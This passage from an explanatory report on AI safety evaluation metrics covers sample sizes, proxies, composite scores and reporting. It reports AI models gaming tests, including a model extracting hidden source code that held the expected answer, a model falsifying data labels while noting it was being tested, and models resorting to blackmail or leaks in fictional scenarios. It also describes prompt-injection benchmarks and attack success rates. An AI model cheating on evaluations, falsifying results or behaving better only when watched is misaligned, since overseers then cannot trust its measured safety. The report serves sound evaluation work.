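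If the outcome were ten times rarer, researchers would need about 3,500 people per group to detect a rise from 0.66% to 1.32%. A developer could therefore learn more from a trial that measured an intermediate step than from one that measured an outcome even closer to harm.

Small samples are especially dangerous in safety evaluations because developers often hope to find no difference. With too few participants, an AI developer will probably fail to show that its model is dangerous, and may present that as good news. A drug company, by contrast, has a reason to avoid small samples, because it will probably fail to show that its drug works if it tests too few patients.

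### What a clean result is worth

Many safety tests end without a single failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change an evaluator's mind. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the risk is elevated, and the model fails on a share p of trials, with the hypothesis that the risk is acceptable, and it fails on a smaller share, rp. Here r is between 0 and 1, so r = 0.5 means the model fails half as often if the risk is acceptable.

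If the n trials are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ when the risk is elevated and (1 − rp)ⁿ when it is acceptable. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A clean result multiplies the odds that the risk is elevated by Λ. Let τ be the largest multiplier that the evaluator will accept as sufficient evidence, so that τ = 0.5 means at least halving the odds. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

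ln Λ ≈ −np(1 − r)

Setting this equal to ln τ and solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

For a 1% harm rate, with r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the approximation gives 139 trials, and the exact expression gives 138, which is Kaur's figure. Here are the exact numbers for other cases, all with r = 0.5.

| Reduction in the odds of elevated risk | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
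|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10-fold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100-fold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a clean run on all of them gives Λ = 0.77, so an evaluator who started at even odds would still put the chance of elevated risk at 44%. At a harm rate of 1%, the same clean run would reduce that chance to about 7%.

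Kaur derives τ from how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds of elevated risk before the test are O₀, then τ = 1/(L × O₀). A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay needs τ = 0.01.

The formula gives the number of clean trials that would be convincing, but an acceptable model may be unlikely to produce them. If the dangerous model fails on 1% of trials and r = 0.5, the acceptable model fails on 0.5%. Its chance of completing 915 trials without a failure is only about 1%, so the regulator would reject nearly every acceptable model. If the acceptable model failed a tenth as often as the dangerous one, 509 clean trials would be enough, and it would have a 60% chance of producing them. When the difference between the failure rates is smaller, evaluators should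 run more trials and allow a few failures.

For the same reason, a single failure can be evidence of acceptable risk. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times on 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure cuts the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold. Kaur reports that a clean run in this case carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure.

All of these numbers assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results on the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

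#### A more revealing test

Improving a test can sometimes give evaluators more evidence than enlarging it. In Kaur's example, a team of expert testers would get harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail with a new model, the odds that it is dangerous fall ninefold. An evaluator would need about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% to reduce the odds as much. But if the testers would succeed with 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, their failure would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur concludes that an attack success rate is not enough to show how much evidence a failed attack provides.

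To estimate how often a test detects a dangerous model, evaluators need a model they know to be dangerous. The company could train a version of its assistant to make improper transfers and check whether the test detects it. The estimate could be too high if the real assistant recognises the test and behaves better during it.

For the rarest harms, even a very large test may not be enough. With 100,000 independent trials and r = 0.5, a clean result can't halve the odds of elevated risk if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that evaluators in this position rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

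### The scoring rule is part of the metric

The harm rate in Kaur's formula depends on the scoring rule, so evaluators who use the same metric name but different scoring rules have chosen different metrics. A recent evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its *50% time horizon*. This is how long a human expert would take to complete a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the human time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. In January, METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours.

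When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
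|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. The choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

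None of the rules for scoring cheating is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do without cheating, but it could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. If cheating counts as success, the time a person would need for the task no longer describes the difficulty of what the model did, because finding an answer key can be quick even when the task would take a person a week. This is a problem even for someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means, who might otherwise prefer this rule.

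Leaving out the cheating attempts is neutral only if the model is equally likely to cheat on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

METR's standard scoring rule was already in place, so readers know which estimate it would ordinarily have reported, but METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Choosing a scoring rule in advance prevents evaluators from picking a convenient number, but they may still have to conclude that the test failed.

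### Learning from past experiments

Technology companies often choose proxies by checking how well they worked in earlier experiments. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* how they did this for a large recommendation system at Google. They ultimately wanted to increase the number of daily users, measured over the last week of a 30-day experiment. Most experiments changed this number too little to detect, so they needed a proxy.

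Zito and colleagues judged each candidate on two properties:

- *Sensitivity* is how readily a metric detects a change. They measured it as the share of past experiments in which the metric showed a statistically significant effect.
- *Directionality* is how well a metric's movements agree with the long-term outcome. They measured it as the correlation, across past experiments, between the early effect on the metric and the later effect on daily users.

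Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive metrics tended to correlate more weakly with the long-term outcome. The early count of daily users had the strongest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. Safety evaluators face the same conflict between how closely a metric tracks the outcome and how much statistical power it provides.

The team combined several metrics into a weighted average. A computer searched for *Pareto optimal* weights, meaning that no other weights could improve either sensitivity or correlation without reducing the other. People then chose one combination from that set.

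They tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early count of daily users. When the long-term outcome changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early count. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, and it did so less than 1% of the time in the team's other analyses. These comparisons cover only cases in which the long-term outcome changed enough to detect.

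The company with the payment assistant could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose it has records of 12 past updates that clearly changed the number of improper payments completed in its replica. These invented results show how often two proxies detected the change.

| Proxy | Updates with a detectable change | Right direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 11 | 7 | 4 |
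| Transfer calls | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The refusal rate is more sensitive, but it was wrong in 4 of the 11 updates where it changed. Transfer calls missed four updates but were right in all eight where they changed. The company should prefer transfer calls, because testing more requests can address missed changes but can't correct a proxy that moves in the wrong direction. Still, eight correct results are compatible with a true error rate as high as 31%.

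Safety evaluators seldom have even this much data. A developer may release a few major models a year, each with many changes, while a website can run hundreds of small experiments. The closest equivalent so far is probably OpenAI's comparison of its forecasts with outcomes after release, which covered only 13 changes.

Zito and colleagues, like Schultzberg, assume that future changes will resemble past ones, which is more reasonable for small adjustments to a recommendation system than for new AI models. Even at Google, the team recalculates its proxy every five or six months. To check that the changes launched on the proxy's evidence improved the outcome, the team also recommends withholding all of them from some users for a long time.

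Their first advice is to check whether a proxy is necessary. A larger or longer experiment, or one limited to the people a change affects, may make it possible to measure the real outcome directly.

### A selection procedure

The company can now choose a primary metric for its payment assistant from four candidates, listed from closest to the harm to furthest from it.

| Candidate | What could still prevent a loss | Can the company collect several hundred cases? |
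|---|---|---|
| Money lost in live use | Nothing | No, staff make only about 60 improper requests a year |
| Payment completed in a replica of the payment system | The bank blocks or reverses the real payment | Yes |
| Transfer call | The payment system rejects the call | Yes |
| Failure to refuse in words | The assistant never makes the call | Yes |

The order of the steps matters, because each one limits the choices in the next. All the figures are invented.

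1. Write down the decision and the claim that would justify it. The company is deciding whether to connect the assistant to live payments. The 60 improper requests a year average £40,000 each, and the finance director will accept an expected loss of £24,000 a year. If nobody stops the payments, the assistant must complete fewer than 1% of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body, advises evaluators to consider whether they need this kind of absolute limit or a comparison with existing alternatives. If clerks already approve 2% of improper requests under pressure, the company might compare the assistant with them instead.

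2. Trace how the harm would happen and find a measure for each stage. The table does this for the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing evaluations on a detailed account of the threat, and testing the whole system as well as the model. For the company, that means including the software that checks signatures. It should also include both impatient employees and fraudsters among the people making requests.

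3. Calculate how many cases would settle the question. If the assistant completes no payments in 299 independent requests, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.25% would have less than an even chance of passing that test. With 773 requests and a limit of three completed payments, the company would have the same protection against a bad assistant, and the good one would pass about 87% of the time.

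4. Choose the closest measure that can supply those cases. Live losses would take about 13 years to collect, so the company chooses completed payments in the replica. If it had no replica, it could build one, or use transfer calls and claim only that the assistant seldom attempts improper payments.

5. Check whether a useless system could pass. An assistant that never paid anyone would have a perfect score, so the company also needs a minimum rate for completing legitimate payments.

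6. Write the scoring rule, including the awkward cases, and try it on a few requests that won't appear in the main test. The company requires a second signature only above £10,000, so the assistant might split £40,000 into four payments of £10,000. The company decides to count that as one improper payment. It also counts a payment with an invented signature, and repeats any run in which the replica crashes before the assistant has acted.

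7. Record the metric, threshold, number of requests and scoring rule, then run the test. The company names refusals and transfer calls as secondary metrics. It keeps the people who score the payments from knowing which version they are scoring.

If four payments go through, the assistant has failed, and the company can't launch it even if the refusal rate rises to 95%. The company can use the transcripts to find out what went wrong and retrain the assistant, but it then needs new requests for the next test. It should also count its attempts. An assistant with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so if the company kept submitting equally bad versions, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the first ten passed.

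## Combining several metrics

The company's payment assistant now has to stop nearly all improper payments and complete most legitimate ones. Suppose a new version stops 90% of improper payments (its safety rate, S) and completes 80% of legitimate ones (its completion rate, C). The company can combine these rates in at least five ways, which differ in how much a high rate on one can make up for a low rate on the other.

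A quick way to check a rule for combining metrics is to apply it to a *constant policy*, a system that gives the same response to every case. An assistant that refuses every payment has a safety rate of 100% and a completion rate of 0%, and one that makes every payment has the reverse. Both should score poorly under the rule because neither uses any judgement.

| Rule | How it works | What one rate can make up for | Result for a constant policy |
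|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | wS + (1 − w)C, with w between 0 and 1 | Any shortfall, at a fixed rate of exchange | Refusing everything scores w |
| Harmonic mean | 2SC / (S + C) | A small shortfall, but hardly anything when one rate is near zero | Both policies score 0 |
| Gate | Reject any version with S below a limit, then rank the rest by C | Nothing below the limit | Refusing everything passes the gate but ranks last |
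| Co-primary requirement | Pass a version only if S and C both meet their limits | Nothing | Both policies fail |
| Joint outcome | Count the matched pairs in which the assistant stops the improper payment and completes the legitimate one | Nothing within a pair, but success on one pair offsets failure on another | Both policies score 0 |

For the version in the example, the equal-weight average is 85% and the harmonic mean is 84.7%. They differ much more when one rate is very low. With rates of 100% and 20%, the average is 60% and the harmonic mean is 33%.

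The weights in an average determine how much of a gain in one metric offsets a loss in another. With equal weights, a percentage point of completion makes up for a point of safety, even if an improper payment costs £40,000 and an unfinished legitimate one takes up ten minutes of a clerk's time. Giving safety a weight of 0.9 makes each point of it worth nine points of completion, but an assistant that refuses everything then scores 90%.

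Co-primary metrics avoid this, but they make the company more likely to reject a good version by chance. A good assistant passes the company's safety test about 87% of the time. If it passes the test of legitimate payments 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it passes both only about 78% of the time. If the metrics are independent and each has 80% power, adding a third requirement cuts the overall power from 64% to 51%. Evaluators should therefore add a requirement only if they would reject a version for failing it.

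### A good F1 score without judgement

A harmonic mean is only as good as the rates it combines. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each one is unsafe. Its headline score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches.

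In the version of R-Judge they used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, a share of π = 0.527. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1 and its precision is π. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.690

The constant policy outscores five of the 21 models that gave enough usable answers. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The constant policy's score also depends on the share of records that are unsafe, and would be 0.947 if that share were 90%.

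F1 combines precision and recall, and neither counts correct "safe" verdicts. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 97% of the harmless records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B caught nearly all the unsafe records but passed only 4% of the harmless ones. Its published rates also imply an F1 of about 0.70, but a company using it as a monitor would get an alarm for almost every record.

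*Balanced accuracy* is the average of a model's accuracy on unsafe records and its accuracy on harmless ones. It separates the two models, with o3-mini scoring 0.76 and Llama 0.52, while the constant policy scores 0.5. It works better here because it includes the rate that F1 leaves out. Wang and colleagues note that statisticians already knew this about F1, and they recommend reporting all four counts of right and wrong verdicts.

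### Benchmarks that disagree

Developers often compare models on a single safety score. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of benchmark matters. They ran R-Judge alongside three benchmarks in which the model acts as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether the model obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data its tools return. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for a useful comparison, but 18 have results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

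Here are five of the 18, with higher scores meaning safer. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | R-Judge (harmless records passed) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

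Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge score of the 18 models. This is unlikely to be due to the particular test questions chosen, because the rankings barely changed when the researchers resampled the questions. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being invalid.

Some of the scores are also less reliable than they look. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incapable model can score well. On InjecAgent, only 116 of Llama's 300 outputs were valid enough to score. Llama's score would be 0.12 if the other 184 all counted as successful attacks and 0.74 if they all counted as safe.

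Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found similar disagreement among four benchmarks' rankings of twelve models. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings).

Averaging benchmarks like these gives a single ranking, but it is hard to tell what it measures. If three scores are unrelated and equally spread out, their average explains only a third of the variation in each. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen have almost the same average, yet nano completed far more of the harmful tasks. A company worried about staff misusing an agent should therefore prefer Qwen, but could not see why from the average. Averaging makes more sense for benchmarks that test the same behaviour with different questions, where it reduces noise.

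#### Small panels of models

Wang and colleagues at first thought they had found a trade-off. Among seven models, those that passed more of R-Judge's harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what two unrelated measures would produce by chance.

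Other correlations also weakened as more models were tested. The correlation between R-Judge's harmless-record score and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20. Models with more general knowledge seemed more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40, though that change could be chance.

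An evaluator who checks a proxy against a closer measure on seven models could therefore find a strong relationship where none exists. Even 18 models may be too few. Leaving out one developer's models at a time changed the correlation from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. This check is easy to do and worth repeating because models from one developer are often alike.

The strongest relationship Wang and colleagues found was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) after they adjusted for general knowledge, a possible shared cause. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence that AgentHarm measures compliance, but not that it measures safety in general. They detected no relationship between any of the three benchmarks and success at ordinary tasks, but the study could reliably detect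 only correlations above about 0.6.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran each one once per benchmark. They also planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they describe all the analyses as exploratory. These limitations don't affect the F1 result, because anyone can calculate it from the share of unsafe records.

### Composites that hide a conflict

Medical researchers often combine several outcomes into one *composite endpoint*, which counts a patient if any of the outcomes occurs. The CREST trial compared surgery with stents for narrowed arteries in the neck. Its primary endpoint was any stroke, heart attack or death around the time of the procedure, or a later stroke on the treated side within four years. According to *Carotid Artery Stenting*, the rates did not differ significantly, at 7.2% with stents and 6.8% with surgery. American guidelines then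 recommended stents as a reasonable alternative for some patients.

The components of the composite moved in opposite directions. *Factors Influencing Decision Making for Carotid Endarterectomy versus Stenting* reports that 4.1% of patients with stents had a stroke within 30 days, compared with 2.3% after surgery. *Bias in the use of randomized trials for carotid stenosis management* reports 28 heart attacks after surgery and 14 after stenting. Stents therefore led to about 23 more strokes and 14 fewer heart attacks. The same paper objects that the heart attacks served as a "balancing act" that made the treatments look equivalent. The composite counted both events equally, but whether the treatments are equivalent for a patient depends on how much worse that patient considers a stroke than a heart attack.

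The option that clearly wins on a composite can also do worse on a serious component. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives the example of SYNTAX, a trial comparing bypass surgery with stents for heart disease. Within a year, 12.4% of surgery patients had died or had a stroke, heart attack or repeat procedure, compared with 17.8% of those with stents. But patients with stents had a quarter as many strokes. They did worse on the composite largely because they needed more than twice as many repeat procedures. As *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* explains, the most common component mostly determines the result, even if it is the least important.

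Researchers use composite metrics because they count more events, which makes estimates more precise. The gain can be large when failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator tests for five kinds of dangerous action, each with a limit of 0.1% of requests. Showing with 95% confidence that one kind is below its limit takes 2,995 requests without a failure. Showing that all five together are below 0.5% takes only 598. The smaller test can't rule out that one kind occurs in 0.4% of requests, so it is adequate only if the evaluator cares mainly about the total.

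*The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management* lists Montori and colleagues' conditions for a valid composite. Its components should matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to the treatment. Improper payments to new suppliers and to existing ones might meet these conditions. Improper payments and refusals of legitimate payments would not, since making an assistant more cautious usually reduces the first and increases the second.

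### Counting both results in the same pair

As with refusals and forbidden calls, separate rates of 90% for safety and 80% for completion don't show how often the assistant gets both right. Suppose the test has 100 matched pairs, each with an improper payment and a similar legitimate one. The assistant makes 10 of the improper payments and fails to complete 20 of the legitimate ones. If the 10 unsafe pairs are all among the 20 incomplete ones, it gets 80 pairs entirely right. If there is no overlap, it gets only 70 right. In general, the joint rate J lies within these limits:

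max(0, S + C − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(S, C)

Drug trials use a similar measure, the *multi-component endpoint*. In an FDA example for a diabetes treatment, a patient counts as a success only if they have normal blood sugar control and no episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) applies the idea to office agents. It pairs each suspicious case with a legitimate one that has the same business goal but different permissions. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the suspicious case but takes effect later in the legitimate one, so the agent must check the date to get both right.

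They tested 12 models on 375 cases, three times each. The table shows five of the models and a constant policy. The last column and the constant policy's results are calculated.

| Model | Safety | Completion | Both right | Average with 90% weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% | 92.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.1% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
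| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% | 83.3% | 97.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 83.2% | 95.7% | 79.3% | 84.5% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

On the weighted average, refusing everything would beat six of the 12 models. On the joint rate, it comes last.

In this data, the joint rate weights S and C almost equally. It equals S + C − 1 plus the share of pairs in which the model gets both cases wrong. That share was under 1% (55 of 6,594 pairs), because a model that was too cautious for one case was usually cautious enough for the other. As a result, the joint rate ranks all 12 models in the same order as an equal-weight average. It ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 above GPT-6.1 Sol, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 took prohibited actions about seven times as often. A company that considers such actions much worse than unfinished work should require models to pass a safety threshold before it compares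 their joint rates.

Matched pairs also cover only the situations their designers included. In a follow-up study with six models, Zhao and Lin removed the records that showed whether an action was allowed. The models took the restricted action in 10.3% of these runs, compared with 3.5% when the records showed it was forbidden. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 failures. In one of them, agents needed a complete running total before exporting data, but they exported it without the total in 26 of 36 runs. The company's test should therefore include payments whose approval record is missing.

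The joint rate also depends on scoring decisions. Zhao and Lin left out 174 runs on legitimate cases because the model had asked for verification and the test had no reply prepared. Counting them as failures would lower GPT-6 Luna's joint rate from 64.6% to 56.9%. The final scorer, which uses fixed checks, was right on 266 of 284 cases designed to expose its mistakes. An earlier version was right on only 178, partly because it didn't check most of the legitimate cases for harm.

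### Harm first, with success alongside

A single robot run can show both whether the robot caused harm and whether it did its job. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) tests AI models that control a robot arm and classifies each run as harmful, safe and successful, or safe but incomplete. A run that causes harm or creates a clear danger counts as harmful even if it finishes the task. The harm rate is the primary metric, and the rate of safe success is an auxiliary one.

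Zhu and colleagues also built LEASH, a safeguard that reviews the task and each action before the robot proceeds. The table shows results from 92 simulated tasks. The last column is calculated, and the results for a motionless robot are derived from the scoring rules.

| System | Harm | Safe success | Safe but incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 79.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with LEASH | 0.0% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
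| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 23.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna with LEASH | 12.7% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| A robot that never moves | 0.0% | 31.5% | 68.5% |

The motionless robot causes no harm. It also scores higher on safe success than GPT-6 Luna without LEASH, because refusing is the right response to 29 of the 92 tasks. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service that the researchers tested on a smaller set of tasks, also caused no harm, but only 28.2% of its runs were safe successes, all on types of task where refusing or stopping counts as success.

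Reporting both metrics also shows that most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement with LEASH came from more runs ending safely without finishing the task. Harm fell by 11.2 percentage points, while safe success rose by only 1.8. Leaving a task unfinished is better than passing a knife over someone's hand, but it doesn't mean the robot has learned to do the work safely.

On a physical robot, each of four models with LEASH caused no harm and succeeded in 11 of 13 tasks. With only 13 runs each, their true harm rates could plausibly be as high as 21%. The two tasks they failed both involved a knife near a person. Someone who wanted a kitchen assistant would need to know that, and could not learn it from an overall rate.

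Harm is a reasonable primary metric for deciding whether people can safely stand near the robot, but deciding whether to buy it also requires a minimum for safe success.

### When to use a single number

A composite is at its best when evaluators can express every outcome in the same unit. Suppose staff ask the payment assistant to make 6,000 legitimate payments a year, and each one it fails to complete costs £5 of a clerk's time. With the same 60 improper requests a year as before, averaging £40,000, the expected annual cost is

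£2,400,000 × (1 − S) + £30,000 × (1 − C)

| Assistant | Safety | Completion | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 99.5% | 80% | £18,000 |
| Version Y | 98.5% | 98% | £36,600 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | £30,000 |

Refusing everything ranks above version Y. This ranking is correct because, with these costs, the company would do better to leave the payments to its clerks. The formula gives a single ranking, and anyone who disagrees with it can see which figure to dispute.

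Few safety evaluations have weights as well founded as these. Evaluators have no agreed measure of the harm done by encouraging a delusion or helping someone plan an attack, so the weights are a matter of opinion, and the ranking may depend on them. In the DeputyBench results, Gemini 4 ranks above GPT-6.1 Sol until safety's weight passes about 87%. An evaluator who publishes a weighted average should also report the weights at which the ranking changes, the separate rates, and a constant policy's score.

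A composite therefore suits comparisons in which a mistake is easy to correct, such as choosing which of several prototypes to develop further. It also suits counts of similar rare failures. For a launch, gates or co-primary metrics are safer, because a good result on one component shouldn't excuse a dangerous result on another. The company can use both methods by first rejecting any version that exceeds its limit for improper payments or falls below its minimum for legitimate ones, then choosing the remaining version with the lowest composite cost.

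## Reporting metrics that can diverge

The company's finance director didn't watch the tests of the payment assistant and will use a written report to decide whether to launch it. Suppose the report says that refusals of improper requests rose from 70% to 90%, and that the new version made improper transfer calls on 25% of requests. Without the old version's rate of 20%, the director can't tell that improper calls became more common. Even with that figure, the director wouldn't know whether both metrics came from the same requests, or whether the increase in improper calls could be due to chance.

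The report has to give both metrics before and after the change, with enough detail to rule out other explanations, such as a different test, chance, a judge's mistakes or lost data.

### What to include

Both metrics should come from the same cases, the same versions of the system and the same settings. Settings matter because they can change the size of an improvement. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Without instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, the rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The instructions reduce the improvement from about 15 percentage points to 5, so reporting only the results without them would exaggerate what users gain from the new model.

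Evaluators can't always use the same baseline model for every metric. In one test by Apollo Research, an outside organisation, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also found that Astra often wrote that it was in a test. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. Its results therefore can't show whether the drop in falsification from Sol to Astra came with a rise in awareness. OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's testing, explains the substitution. Any report should do the same when two metrics have different baselines.

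Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators who report attack success rates to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. The number of attempts is also one of these conditions. For example, OpenAI reports that attackers who hid instructions in Astra's data had an estimated 8.5% success rate across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

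Reports should give counts and uncertainty intervals alongside percentages. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to Ulurmak and Kurban. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's accuracy. In an analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that such statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

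The report should also include a table counting each combination of refusal and transfer. When two versions receive the same requests, the report should count the requests on which only one version failed, because the interval for the change depends on them. It should give the judge's error rates and the number of crashed and unusable runs separately for each version, and state what the result would be if all those runs had been failures.

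The report should name the primary metric and the date the evaluators chose it. If they later change how they score it, they should publish both results, because the scoring method can change which model scores higher. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the adjusted score rose from 56.5 to 57.0, but the unadjusted score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. Sol's answers were about a quarter shorter, so whether it did better than GPT-5.5 depends on how much the extra length helped the people asking.

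Corrections should be easy to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a dated log that includes even a change from 70.7% to 70.6%. According to OpenAI's log for Astra, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores on 22 September after discovering a misconfigured test. The log also shows that on 9 September, to reduce confusion, OpenAI removed a plot comparing metrics. Keeping the plot and adding a correction would have been better, because anyone who had relied on it could then see what had changed.

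### What each result supports

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim. A *descriptive* claim is about what happened in the test, such as "the new version made fewer improper payments on these requests". An *inferential* claim extends this to the wider set of requests the test represents. An *evaluative* claim, such as "the new version is safer", also assumes the metric captures what people mean by safety.

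The table gives the strongest claim that each pair of results supports. A metric counts as improved or worsened if the whole 95% interval for its change is on one side of zero.

| Refusals (proxy) | Improper payments (closer measure) | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Improved | The new version refuses more often and makes fewer improper payments. Refusals were a good guide to this change, but may not be to the next. |
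| Improved | Worsened, or any improvement is too small to matter | The metrics diverged. The rise in refusals is no evidence that the new version makes fewer improper payments. |
| Did not improve | Improved | The new version makes fewer improper payments, although refusals don't show it. |
| Worsened | Worsened | The new version is worse on both, and the fall in refusals was a correct warning. |
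| Improved | Inconclusive | The new version refuses more often. Its effect on payments is unknown, so the test has not established divergence either. |

Failing to detect an improvement doesn't show that there was none. Suppose the old version makes 20 improper payments on 100 requests, and the new one makes 17 on another 100. The 95% interval for the change in the improper payment rate runs from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of 8. Because the data are compatible with a large improvement, the company can say only that it didn't detect one.

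With 10,000 requests per version and rates of 20.0% and 19.9%, the interval would run from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 1.0. If the company had decided beforehand that a fall of less than 5 points wouldn't matter, it could now conclude that there was no worthwhile improvement, though no test can show that the change was exactly zero.

### A sample report

Here is how the company might report its test. The figures are invented. Version 4 is the assistant before retraining, and version 5 is the assistant after.

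| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to connect version 5 to live payments |
| Primary metric | Improper payments completed in the replica of the payment system, with a limit of 3 on 773 requests. Recorded on 2 March, before the test |
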